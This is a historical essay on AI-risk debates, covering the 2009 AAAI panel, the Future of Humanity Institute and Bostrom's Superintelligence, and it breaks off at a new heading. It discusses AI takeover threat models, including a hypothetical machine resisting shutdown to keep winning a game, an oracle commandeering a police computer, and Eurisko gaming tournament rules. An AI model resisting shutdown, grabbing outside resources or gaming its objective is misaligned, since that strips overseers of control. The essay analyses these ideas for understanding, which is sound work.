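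The announcement does not mention transhumanism or science fiction, but six months earlier Muehlhauser had written that concern about AI risk reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He also wrote that the institute had acquired some bad reputation that a new organisation could have avoided. The old name linked the institute both to Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts and to the sudden intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser no longer considered essential to its case. The new name dropped those associations, while the institute kept its stated mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

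Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and by July 2022 it had given the institute more than $14.7 million.

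## Why AI researchers did not give the warning: the AAAI panel of 2008–2009

While the Singularity Institute was running its yearly summits, the AI profession gave its only formal answer of the period to the warning about superintelligence. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said computer scientists would sooner or later have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines.

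### Twenty-five insiders

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs, and nearly all of them were established AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel did not include Vinge, Moravec or anyone from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

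AAAI asked the panel to respond to the concern that people might lose control of intelligent computers. It named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity as sources of the concern, along with popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. It also asked whether researchers should draw up guidelines for their own work, or policies to limit what autonomous systems can do. The question was therefore fairly open, and the people who set it knew that the concern did not come only from fiction.

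The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, the chief academic officer of a computer science institute in Chicago, led the first, on the pace of progress and on control. Milind Tambe led the second, on disruptive advances in the nearer future, and David Waltz led the third, on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by phone and email, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In July, six panelists joined the chairs to present highlights to the profession at its international conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the session as lasting an hour. The chairs issued an interim report in August.

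### The interim report

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. But the panel's members all thought human-level AI possible in principle, according to *Smart machines* (Campbell 2009), a *New Scientist* article on the Pasadena session. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years away.

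The chairs traced the concern about control to lay people, science fiction writers and futurists. They described a range of "radical" views, from Kurzweil's technological utopia to fears of a "rise of intelligent machines", which they said popular novels and films had fuelled. The interim report does not name Good or Vinge, although AAAI had named both when it set up the panel. It does not name Turing or Wiener either, so readers would not learn from it that Wiener had made the case about control in *Science* almost fifty years earlier.

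Grouping Kurzweil with the pessimists makes some sense on the question of speed, because both expected rapid change and evidence of slow progress would count against both. It makes less sense on the question of control, where they disagreed with each other, and the chairs gave no separate argument about control.

The panelists offered little argument on speed either. Campbell gave a reason missing from the report, which was that they knew of no project likely to produce a system able to improve itself. That was a good reason to expect no intelligence explosion in the next few years. It was a weaker reason to expect none within twenty years, which at least one panelist thought might be long enough to reach human-level AI, because such projects could start before then.

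McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations that radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It also wanted to educate people about the benefits of AI and turn their attention to nearer problems. But some panelists called for research to define an "intelligence explosion" more clearly and to distinguish different kinds, which would help show how likely each was. If nobody had yet defined the event well enough to estimate its likelihood, it was early to be reassuring the public that it was unlikely.

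The members also agreed that researchers should develop better ways to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to avoid surprises. This is close to Wiener's concern about machines that do something their owners did not intend. The panel accepted that the problem was real for existing systems, but doubted that it would grow into a catastrophe.

The panelists took other dangers seriously, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University remarked that perhaps the Singularity was "not the biggest of our worries". The panelists worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to learn about people from their data and act against them. According to Campbell, they described a virus that could read a victim's messages, listen to calls and then impersonate the victim with little human help, and most researchers thought they could already build one.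 They also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm, and how living with machines that only appear to care about people would affect them.

### Asking for the reasons

Someone outside the field later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its reasons. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen."

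McAllester had said much the same in July 2009 to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who reported the conversation in a post called *The Singularity* on his blog, Computational Complexity. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. Second, a computer would improve itself and then repeat the process. He thought this might happen within a couple of decades and would certainly happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways no computer can.

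The leader of the subgroup on control therefore expected the event that the report called unlikely. One dissenter among 25 does not make the majority wrong, and a committee's summary usually leaves out some disagreement. But outsiders who cited the report as the view of AI experts could not tell how much those experts disagreed. Horvitz told an interviewer that he had mixed feelings about the Singularity, although he also compared the idea of one of his virtual receptionists taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747.

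The panel did not publish its reasons at greater length over the next few years. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim report in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of scholarly essays, with a note that the final report had still not come out.

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had criticised Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI, also thought the panel too soothing. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010), he grouped its members with Kurzweil as people trying to calm the public. He was willing to accept that machines would go on serving humans, but not that they would serve all humans. He expected mass unemployment, dictators with robot armies, and a society in which the rich could buy larger minds and use them to become richer still. His objection therefore did not depend on humans losing control of machines, which the panel doubted would happen.

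### What changed Selman's mind

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk about five years after the panel met, its co-chair Selman wrote that the general feeling in 2009 had been that developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The reason he gave was that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed to researchers too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the talk, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

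Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching, planning and learning from reward on the assumption that something else would tell the system what was in front of it, but nothing could do that reliably. Even Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself across the desert in 2005, had driven "blind", in his words. Once programs could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect them to decades of existing work on reasoning and planning. His example was RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned to recognise human activities from video, predict what people would do next and plan sequences of hundreds of actions.

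Selman listed further causes. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, used ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took its success as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis", which he credited to Moravec. He acknowledged that AI researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had given up on neural networks. Large human-labelled datasets also helped, as did engineering teams like the one behind IBM's Watson. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on a scale new to the field.

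Selman still saw large gaps, especially in common sense. Told that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a person knows at once that "it" means the table, but a program had trouble working that out. He reported no consensus among researchers about what to do. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder because it already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving limits on their behaviour or by having a separate program watch them. On his slide, he called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited the idea to Stuart Russell, though both the term and the advice had come from Yudkowsky, who was outside the profession.

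### An interest in the product

AI researchers may have left the warning to other people for several reasons, the least flattering being that they had their own product to protect. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell accused his colleagues of "various forms of denial". Some had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others reasoned that because machines have never killed millions of people, they never will.

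Russell was most surprised by a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which claimed that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He compared this to cancer biologists saying they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against anything that looked like an attack on AI. His examples also include two members of the 2009 panel, Ng and Oren Etzioni. Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Etzioni had attributed the concerns of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the fear that every new technology provokes.

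The panel had unanimously called human-level AI possible, so the claim in the AI100 report was a retreat from what leading researchers had said in 2009. Celebrities had attacked AI in the meantime, so the retreat fits Russell's suspicion. But it is better evidence of how researchers behaved after those attacks than of why they were quiet before. In 2009 the panelists volunteered that their work could help thieves, hostile governments and makers of autonomous weapons, so they do not seem to have been protecting a product. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken about the personal data that companies and others were collecting.

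People can also disagree with Russell about priorities without being in denial. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of his book in Physics Today, says superintelligence is less likely to arrive in our children's lifetime than global warming or a world war is to leave them rubbing sticks together for fire.

Researchers can gain professionally by making AI sound powerful. Good, for example, praised his machine's economic value when he wanted large grants for it. McAllester said openly that he expected the chain reaction, so he was not hiding a danger to protect his field. He hoped to achieve it, much as Moravec did. If many builders felt as he did, their professional interest would have affected what they considered a danger more than what they were willing to admit.

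### The cost of earlier promises

Researchers had also learned to be careful about any claim about human-level machines. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that the field had not delivered on such promises, and most British funding for AI soon ended. American military funders also became less generous in the 1970s, a period now called the first AI winter. The second began in the late 1980s, after companies found that expert systems (programs built from rules supplied by human specialists) were expensive to maintain and failed outside a narrow range of problems.

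After that, an ambitious young researcher had good reason to work on a limited problem and avoid talking about thinking machines. A warning about superintelligence would have sounded like another promise of it. Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009 that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, given earlier hopes. In a comment published with the report's 2012 reprint, the AI researcher Itamar Arel said the report reflected "disappointment and frustration" that the long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He thought the breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that dismissing the dangers could prove a historic mistake.

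However, none of these accounts describes a researcher who privately believed the warning and kept quiet to protect a grant. The panelists may have doubted the intelligence explosion because of past disappointments, which would be an ordinary and sensible use of evidence.

A greater difficulty is that the first winter came too late to explain why Simon and his colleagues worried so little about control in the 1960s, when they were confident, well funded and expecting human-level machines within their careers. If fear of looking foolish had been the main obstacle, AI researchers should have given the warning most often then. Instead it came from Good and Wiener, neither of whom made a career in AI.

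### Machines that could not see

Selman's slides support a simpler explanation, that AI systems were too weak to make anyone who worked with them fear an AI takeover. Hofstadter remembered early computers as so rigid that one typing error ruined a program. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled that the goal of making them behave fluidly had once seemed "infinitely far away".

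The same experience made control look easy. Alon Halevy, an editor of one of the field's journals, said he was not at all concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent would take so much work that making it friendly would be relatively simple.

This explanation has the best evidence, because it explains why researchers were unconcerned and also predicts when they would change their minds. Machine perception improved, and within about five years a good fraction of researchers became more worried, though they had known the argument all along. The evidence isn't conclusive, because investment and public attention also grew in those years, and Selman was describing his colleagues' feelings from memory rather than from a survey. Still, he had chaired the panel and had no obvious reason to admit that it had misjudged the pace of progress.

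The weakness of existing systems explains a lack of urgency better than a lack of interest. Wiener was alarmed even by a checkers program that was clumsy in the endgame, because he was thinking about what more capable successors would do. Russell similarly argues that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, since we cannot say how long it would take to build. Weak systems are a reason to delay only if researchers can tell early enough when stronger ones are coming. Selman admitted that the field did not foresee the success of neural networks, which suggests that researchers could not.

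Raj Reddy, who founded the Carnegie Mellon institute where Moravec worked, had made a related mistake about money. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that he expected none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec to come true, and that he doubted society would be willing to invest the billions required. Building robots had given him no special authority on what investors would do, and the companies on Selman's list were soon spending billions.

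### Nobody's subject

Most AI researchers were not trying to build a general intelligence. Dietterich told the Pasadena meeting that much of the field worked on "idiot-savants", systems that are good at one narrow task. Someone who spends a career on route planning or medical diagnosis has no professional duty to ask what would happen if a colleague in another specialty built a general intelligence.

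Some researchers who did aim at general intelligence discussed the danger, though at the edge of the profession. Their own small conference on artificial general intelligence met in March 2009, about two weeks after the Asilomar meeting. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* lists a talk by Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and another by Mark Waser on ethics for self-improving machines. The schedule cannot show how good the talks were or whether the speakers were right.

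Other disciplines had as little reason to take up the question. Chalmers wrote in a 2010 paper that the Singularity had not interested philosophers, cognitive scientists or AI researchers, though one might expect it to. He called this resistance a shame and suggested that the idea's highly speculative flavour might be responsible. The exceptions he listed were Bostrom, a philosopher; Hanson, an economist; Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist; and Moravec, a roboticist, so even the academics who did write about the Singularity had no department or journal in common.

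Chalmers's forecast was well within the panel's range. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over a half. He differed from the panel mostly over how people should respond to a low probability. He thought even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was a reason to think about it, because it might end disease and poverty or end the human race. McAllester's subgroup wanted people outside the field to hear that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn to other problems. The chairs did not discuss the stakes, although the benefits of attention depend on the stakes as well as the odds.

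After Chalmers published his paper in a philosophy of mind journal, other scholars wrote 26 commentaries on it for the journal's symposium, and he wrote a long reply to them. So academics could discuss the subject, and had perhaps been waiting for someone in their own field to treat it as a normal topic. But this exchange came two years before Selman's "change in sentiment" could have gone very far, and nobody who built AI systems had to answer commentaries from philosophers.

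### Unwelcome company

The people who talked about superintelligence may have put respectable researchers off. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, a comparison Rees had made in 2003. In October, Forbes (2009) reported that two hedge fund managers had flown from London to New York for the weekend to attend the Singularity Summit, because they thought the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. It added that many computer scientists remained sceptical of the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the idea.

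After Chalmers gave a talk on the Singularity at the City University of New York, a philosopher in the audience wrote that Chalmers's problem was reading too much science fiction, and also made fun of his haircut. Someone without Chalmers's reputation could expect worse, and might reasonably have chosen a safer subject.

Selman's slides are the best direct evidence for this explanation, since he said that the warnings seemed too alarmist and mentioned that they came from outside. But he did not say that researchers would have believed the same warnings from an insider, and few scholars had responded to Good, even though he did not associate with futurists or transhumanists.

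The futurists also brought some respectable people to the subject. Horvitz set up the panel partly because they had become so vocal, and their summit had drawn in Chalmers. Their publicity made the idea look disreputable but also made it harder for professionals to ignore. Professionals' reluctance to share a platform with them also faded fairly quickly. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, described "What If We Succeed?", a discussion that Russell chaired at the profession's international conference that year. The speakers included Thrun, a recent president of AAAI, and Anders Sandberg, once a regular on the Extropians' email list. She remembered the debate as "intense but cordial".

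### The biologists of 1975

Scientists sometimes warn about their own work. AAAI chose Asilomar to recall the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had voluntarily halted some experiments because they worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. More than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers attended the meeting, which led to guidelines that let the research continue.

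These biologists had careers, grants and a promising technique to protect, just as AI researchers did, yet they spoke out. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain why AI researchers stayed quiet. Horvitz and Selman thought the two situations were very different. In 1975 biologists could already alter genes and the technique was developing quickly, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

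Selman later added two differences. The biologists' experiments put the researchers and the population at immediate risk, and the biologists had practical remedies, such as sealed laboratories and a ban on certain experiments. These remedies made the danger easier to admit, because a biologist could raise the alarm, accept some precautions and go back to work. An AI researcher in 2009 who became convinced of the danger from AI had no similar precaution to propose, and might have had to conclude that the whole field should stop.

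Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinion hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. The biologists had told the public about a danger they had found themselves, whereas the AAAI panel proposed to reassure the public about a danger that other people had described.

### The climate scientists

Climate scientists were in an easier position than either group because the emissions they warned about came mostly from other people's power stations, factories and cars. A climate scientist who concludes that the danger is serious does not have to give up climate science, and may find that the subject has become more important. The AI researchers of 2009 were more like an oil company's engineers, who know a great deal about the product but, because their jobs depend on it, are not the first people to ask whether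 to stop selling it.

Climate science also had measurements. Charles Keeling began his continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air in 1958, and anyone who doubted the warning could look at the rising curve. Like climate scientists, Good, Vinge and the Singularity Institute were outside the industry they were warning about, but nobody could measure how close a machine was to escaping control. They had to rely on arguments and analogies, which a busy researcher could dismiss without explaining away any data.

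Vinge saw another difference in his comment on the 2012 reprint, where he wrote that talk about the Singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that "no one need cry in the wilderness" about it. He expected more and more people to join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". Many people wanted AI to succeed, including most of those best qualified to say what might go wrong, whereas few have ever worked to increase carbon dioxide for its own sake.

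## The Future of Humanity Institute: the warning from a university

In 2005, about three years before the AAAI set up its panel, the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. He had never built AI systems for a living, although his first degree, in Sweden, covered artificial intelligence along with philosophy, mathematics and logic. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had an academic post, and he had a much closer tie to transhumanism than Good or Vinge. The FHI spent its early years mostly on subjects other than superintelligence, and Bostrom's famous book on superintelligence did not appear until 2014.

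### A more respectable transhumanism

Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list in 1996, while a graduate student at the London School of Economics. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015), his dissertation baffled his advisers, who respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions. The dissertation was mainly about an argument that uses probability theory to estimate how long human civilisation will last.

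Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, though Khatchadourian's chronology implies 1997. Bostrom wrote in his 2005 history that they wanted a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. They welcomed people of all political views, whereas the Extropians leaned libertarian. They wrote a short declaration of principles and a longer set of questions and answers, which more than fifty people commented on in draft. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all its work.

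The association also published the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Its first volume included Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Bostrom's paper defining existential risk followed in 2002. Scholars could criticise these papers like any others, but because transhumanists had founded the journal, a sceptic could not take publication there as evidence that anyone outside the movement had approved them.

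Bostrom was already writing about dangerous machines for this audience in the 1990s. In his first paper on superintelligence, he predicted that people would build superior machines if they could guarantee the machines would never harm anyone, and probably even if they could not.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin was an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and owned an island in Bermuda. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book about people who try to prevent global disasters, reports that Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to Oxford's fundraising office. FHI staff liked to say that he had won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom no longer remembers when each dinner took place, and Martin died in 2013.

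In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. FHI's share paid for a few people for three years.

One of them was Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians' list. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls it surprising that FHI ever started. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these at first. Martin cared less about them because he believed that humanity would "make or break" itself in this century. So the institute at Oxford, like the one in California, depended on a wealthy man who already liked the subject. But Martin gave his money to a university, which had its own expectations about what researchers should produce.

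### What the university expected

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU-funded study of human enhancement. The Oxford researchers examined the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Sandberg recalls they tried to deliver what the funder required while keeping some time for the questions that interested them most.

Apart from Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers. They felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", or recognisable to other scholars as academic work. This pressure also limited whom Bostrom could hire, because academics from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels. The researchers met the demand, producing 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. A LessWrong commenter, quoted by Sandberg, explained that chasing academic grants forced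 them into less relevant work, and worried that private donors would then hold that work against them.

The institute's description of itself also became more cautious. In October 2005 the institute promised on its website to study how technology might "transform the human condition". Three years later it promised to bring "excellent scholarship" to big questions. Sandberg calls the later version blander.

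FHI was trying to look respectable, but it could still study human enhancement, the central aim of transhumanism. Oxford already had a centre for practical ethics, which shared offices with FHI, and ethicists were used to arguing about drugs and genes. A warning about superintelligent machines, however, belonged to no established discipline. FHI's researchers had discussed the danger for years and counted it among the risks that worried them most, but they had not yet made it a core part of their academic work.

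Sandberg lists the main sources of money:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School at Oxford, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
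| European Research Council | after *Superintelligence* | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

FHI's first grant was roughly £200,000 a year. The Singularity Institute had a budget of about $541,000 in 2009 and was probably at least as well funded, so Bostrom's main advantage over Yudkowsky in those years was Oxford's name. Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016 to the Martin School and 20 per cent each to Amlin and private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the European enhancement project, so the list is probably incomplete.

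Amlin funded research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit. FHI could choose its subjects freely only after *Superintelligence* had succeeded. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given by 2016.

### Yudkowsky in an Oxford book

Bostrom also used his position to give Yudkowsky a more academic audience. In November 2006 FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published his early essays on reasoning. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, a long-time associate of the institute. The book covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, and included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Yudkowsky also spoke that year at FHI's conference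 on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics.

Russell and Norvig cited the chapter in their textbook a year later. They might have cited Yudkowsky's online writing anyway, but a chapter from a university press is easier to cite in a textbook. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook, which Ough describes as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

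These chapters are weaker evidence that independent scholars had accepted the argument. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for about a decade when he edited the first, and he co-wrote the second. Both men were former Extropians, and a scholar who trusted the publisher's name was partly trusting Bostrom's judgment.

### A chapter that outgrew its book

Bostrom began a book about existential risks in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing while the problems in the other chapters came to seem less compelling, so he moved it into a separate file. In January 2011 he circulated an early manuscript at FHI's first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind also spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next to work on technical AI safety.

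The result was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Bostrom opens it with an unfinished fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper. One suggests learning how to tame owls first, but finding an owl's egg looks so difficult that the others put that off.

Much of his case depends on two claims about goals, which he had already published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so in principle a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical word for lines at right angles. By intelligence he meant skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill does not determine what a machine's goals are. A machine might understand human morality very well and use that understanding only to predict who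 will try to stop it.

If Bostrom is right, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise and kind. But his thesis does not show that dangerous goals are likely. It concerns all possible minds, while engineers will build only some of them, and some methods of building them may produce decent goals more often than others. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect developers to build machines with decent goals.

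The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, restates Omohundro's argument that most final goals give a machine reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win a game has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't win once it's off.

Bostrom's claim about "most goals" has exceptions. A machine whose only goal is to finish one small task by Friday gains little by surviving until Saturday. A machine may also have stronger reasons to leave other people's resources alone than to take them, particularly if it is weak and would lose a fight over them. So the same machine could cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong. This makes Bostrom's claim hard to test on existing systems, since good behaviour by a weak machine fits both his view and his critics'.

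Khatchadourian describes a program from 1981 called Eurisko, which taught itself to play a naval war game. After 10,000 practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament, and its human opponents insisted on new rules. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko is a good example of a machine achieving the goal it was given by means its makers would not have chosen. It is no evidence for the second claim, because it did not try to protect itself or acquire anything outside the game.

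### The oracle and the village idiot

Bostrom also considered whether people could avoid the problem by building a machine that only answers questions, an idea close to Karnofsky's "tool" and Good's "oracle". He doubted that this would clearly be safer, because the machine might have to act in order to find the answer. He gave Khatchadourian the example of asking whether anyone could turn a DeLorean into a time machine. To test its ideas, the machine might use a police computer to impound a DeLorean parked near a clock tower. People could deny a question-answering machine access to outside systems like the police computer, but they would still have to decide whether to act on its answers.

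He thought that learning to control a superintelligence might take longer than building one. He also thought a sudden leap could happen without an intelligence explosion. He imagined researchers working for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and finally a village idiot. Even then, they might see no cause for alarm. But the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so the next step could be very short. Good had made nearly the same point in 1962 with his example of the baby Newton.

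### What came from the outsiders

Little of this was new in 2014. The intelligence explosion was Good's idea. Bostrom had argued that intelligence and goals are independent in 1998, in his comment about park benches on the Extropians' list. The second claim was Omohundro's, and Yudkowsky had already written about machines that kill without hatred. Sandberg claims only that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way. Khatchadourian similarly thought that Bostrom had applied the rigour of analytic philosophy to a mess of ideas from the margins of academic thought.

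This was still useful, because once Bostrom had stated the two claims separately, a critic could say which one was false, or accept both and dispute how likely a very powerful machine was. Caplan had found that hard to do with Yudkowsky's version.

Khatchadourian also suggests that outsiders supplied the ideas because they did not have to make anything work. Once AI researchers had turned to narrow problems, outsiders could imagine success more freely. Eric Horvitz, who chaired the AAAI panel and had known Good, told Khatchadourian that Good used to call many of his ideas "partly baked". Horvitz had watched people outside the field study Good's paper like a Bible.

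Bostrom's own explanation was that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that other academics did not want to be mistaken for them. He had an interest in presenting his book as the first serious treatment, but his account agrees with what Selman wrote in 2009 about researchers' feelings.

### Praise from outside AI

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. The physicist Stephen Hawking repeated its warning, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on the danger from AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

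Two years before the book, Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute lacked impressive endorsements. Bostrom now had them for a very similar argument. His position at Oxford and his clearer writing probably helped, but AI had also improved quickly in those years, and Khatchadourian thought this might be why the book drew such a strong response. Because all three changes came together, we can't tell from the book's success how much the university's name mattered.

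The Oxford name changed how journalists described the people giving the warning. Newspapers had introduced Vinge as a science fiction writer. British tabloids called FHI's researchers "boffins" and put Oxford in their headlines, though the stories were often no more sober. Sandberg complains that media attention took up time and could spread misunderstandings of the institute's work.

Most of the famous supporters had no more experience of AI research than Bostrom, so their praise is weak evidence that his forecasts were right. Khatchadourian observed that the people who denied there was a problem tended to work in AI. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told him it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", but conceded that the field would have to face these questions one day. He had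 once written a short paper about them and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about timing.

Etzioni's position depends on researchers being able to tell when AI is getting close. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of research before they could describe the content of a picture. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio answered that the program did not understand what it saw. That may be true, but he had misjudged what a program could do without understanding.

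Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and technology writer, saw the dispute as religion rather than debate. He thought people were inventing an end of days to cope with being human. Rees and Horvitz had made similar comparisons earlier, and Bostrom's careful style had not ended them. Lanier described a motive but did not say which of Bostrom's two claims he thought was false.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, supported Bostrom. He told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. This is a modest endorsement, since it leaves open how likely those problems are.

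Bostrom was open with these audiences about his transhumanism. Khatchadourian noticed that Bostrom wore an ankle band with contact details for Alcor, the cryonics company, and learned that two colleagues at FHI had also signed up. Bostrom wanted to reassure AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that he was no Luddite, so he told them that it "would be tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity". When one of them said that nobody could hope to contain such a machine, Bostrom replied that people either thought the problem hopeless or expected it to solve itself, and that both groups had found a reason to make no effort now.

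### Publishing where the builders publish

Practitioners also doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there, where people who built AI systems would judge their work. Sandberg says they were also genuinely interested, and that this helped make technical AI safety a credible field. Publishing at these conferences was a harder test than publishing philosophy, because reviewers could ask for a theorem or an experiment.

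Bostrom and his colleagues also began to survey AI researchers. In one poll, the median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific, and Sandberg thinks their main finding was how little researchers agreed. But the institute could cite the surveys in reply to anyone who said that only transhumanists expected such machines within a lifetime.

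Some of FHI's researchers went on to do influential practical work. After working there, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Others worked on a widely used test of whether language models give true answers. By about 2019 the institute had around 40 staff.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and might even have made global risks harder to understand. She objected to sorting risks into separate categories such as AI and disease, and wanted researchers to study the institutions that produce danger. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at another institute, thought the picture of a single machine taking over the world had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many systems. He was reluctant to call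 this a mistake, since there had been little AI to observe when Bostrom was writing, and he credited Bostrom with backing up his fame with substantial research.

Ough raises the possibility that Bostrom made superintelligence too attractive. People such as Altman might have been less alert to its power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can know how they would have acted without his book.

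### From the hiring freeze to the closure

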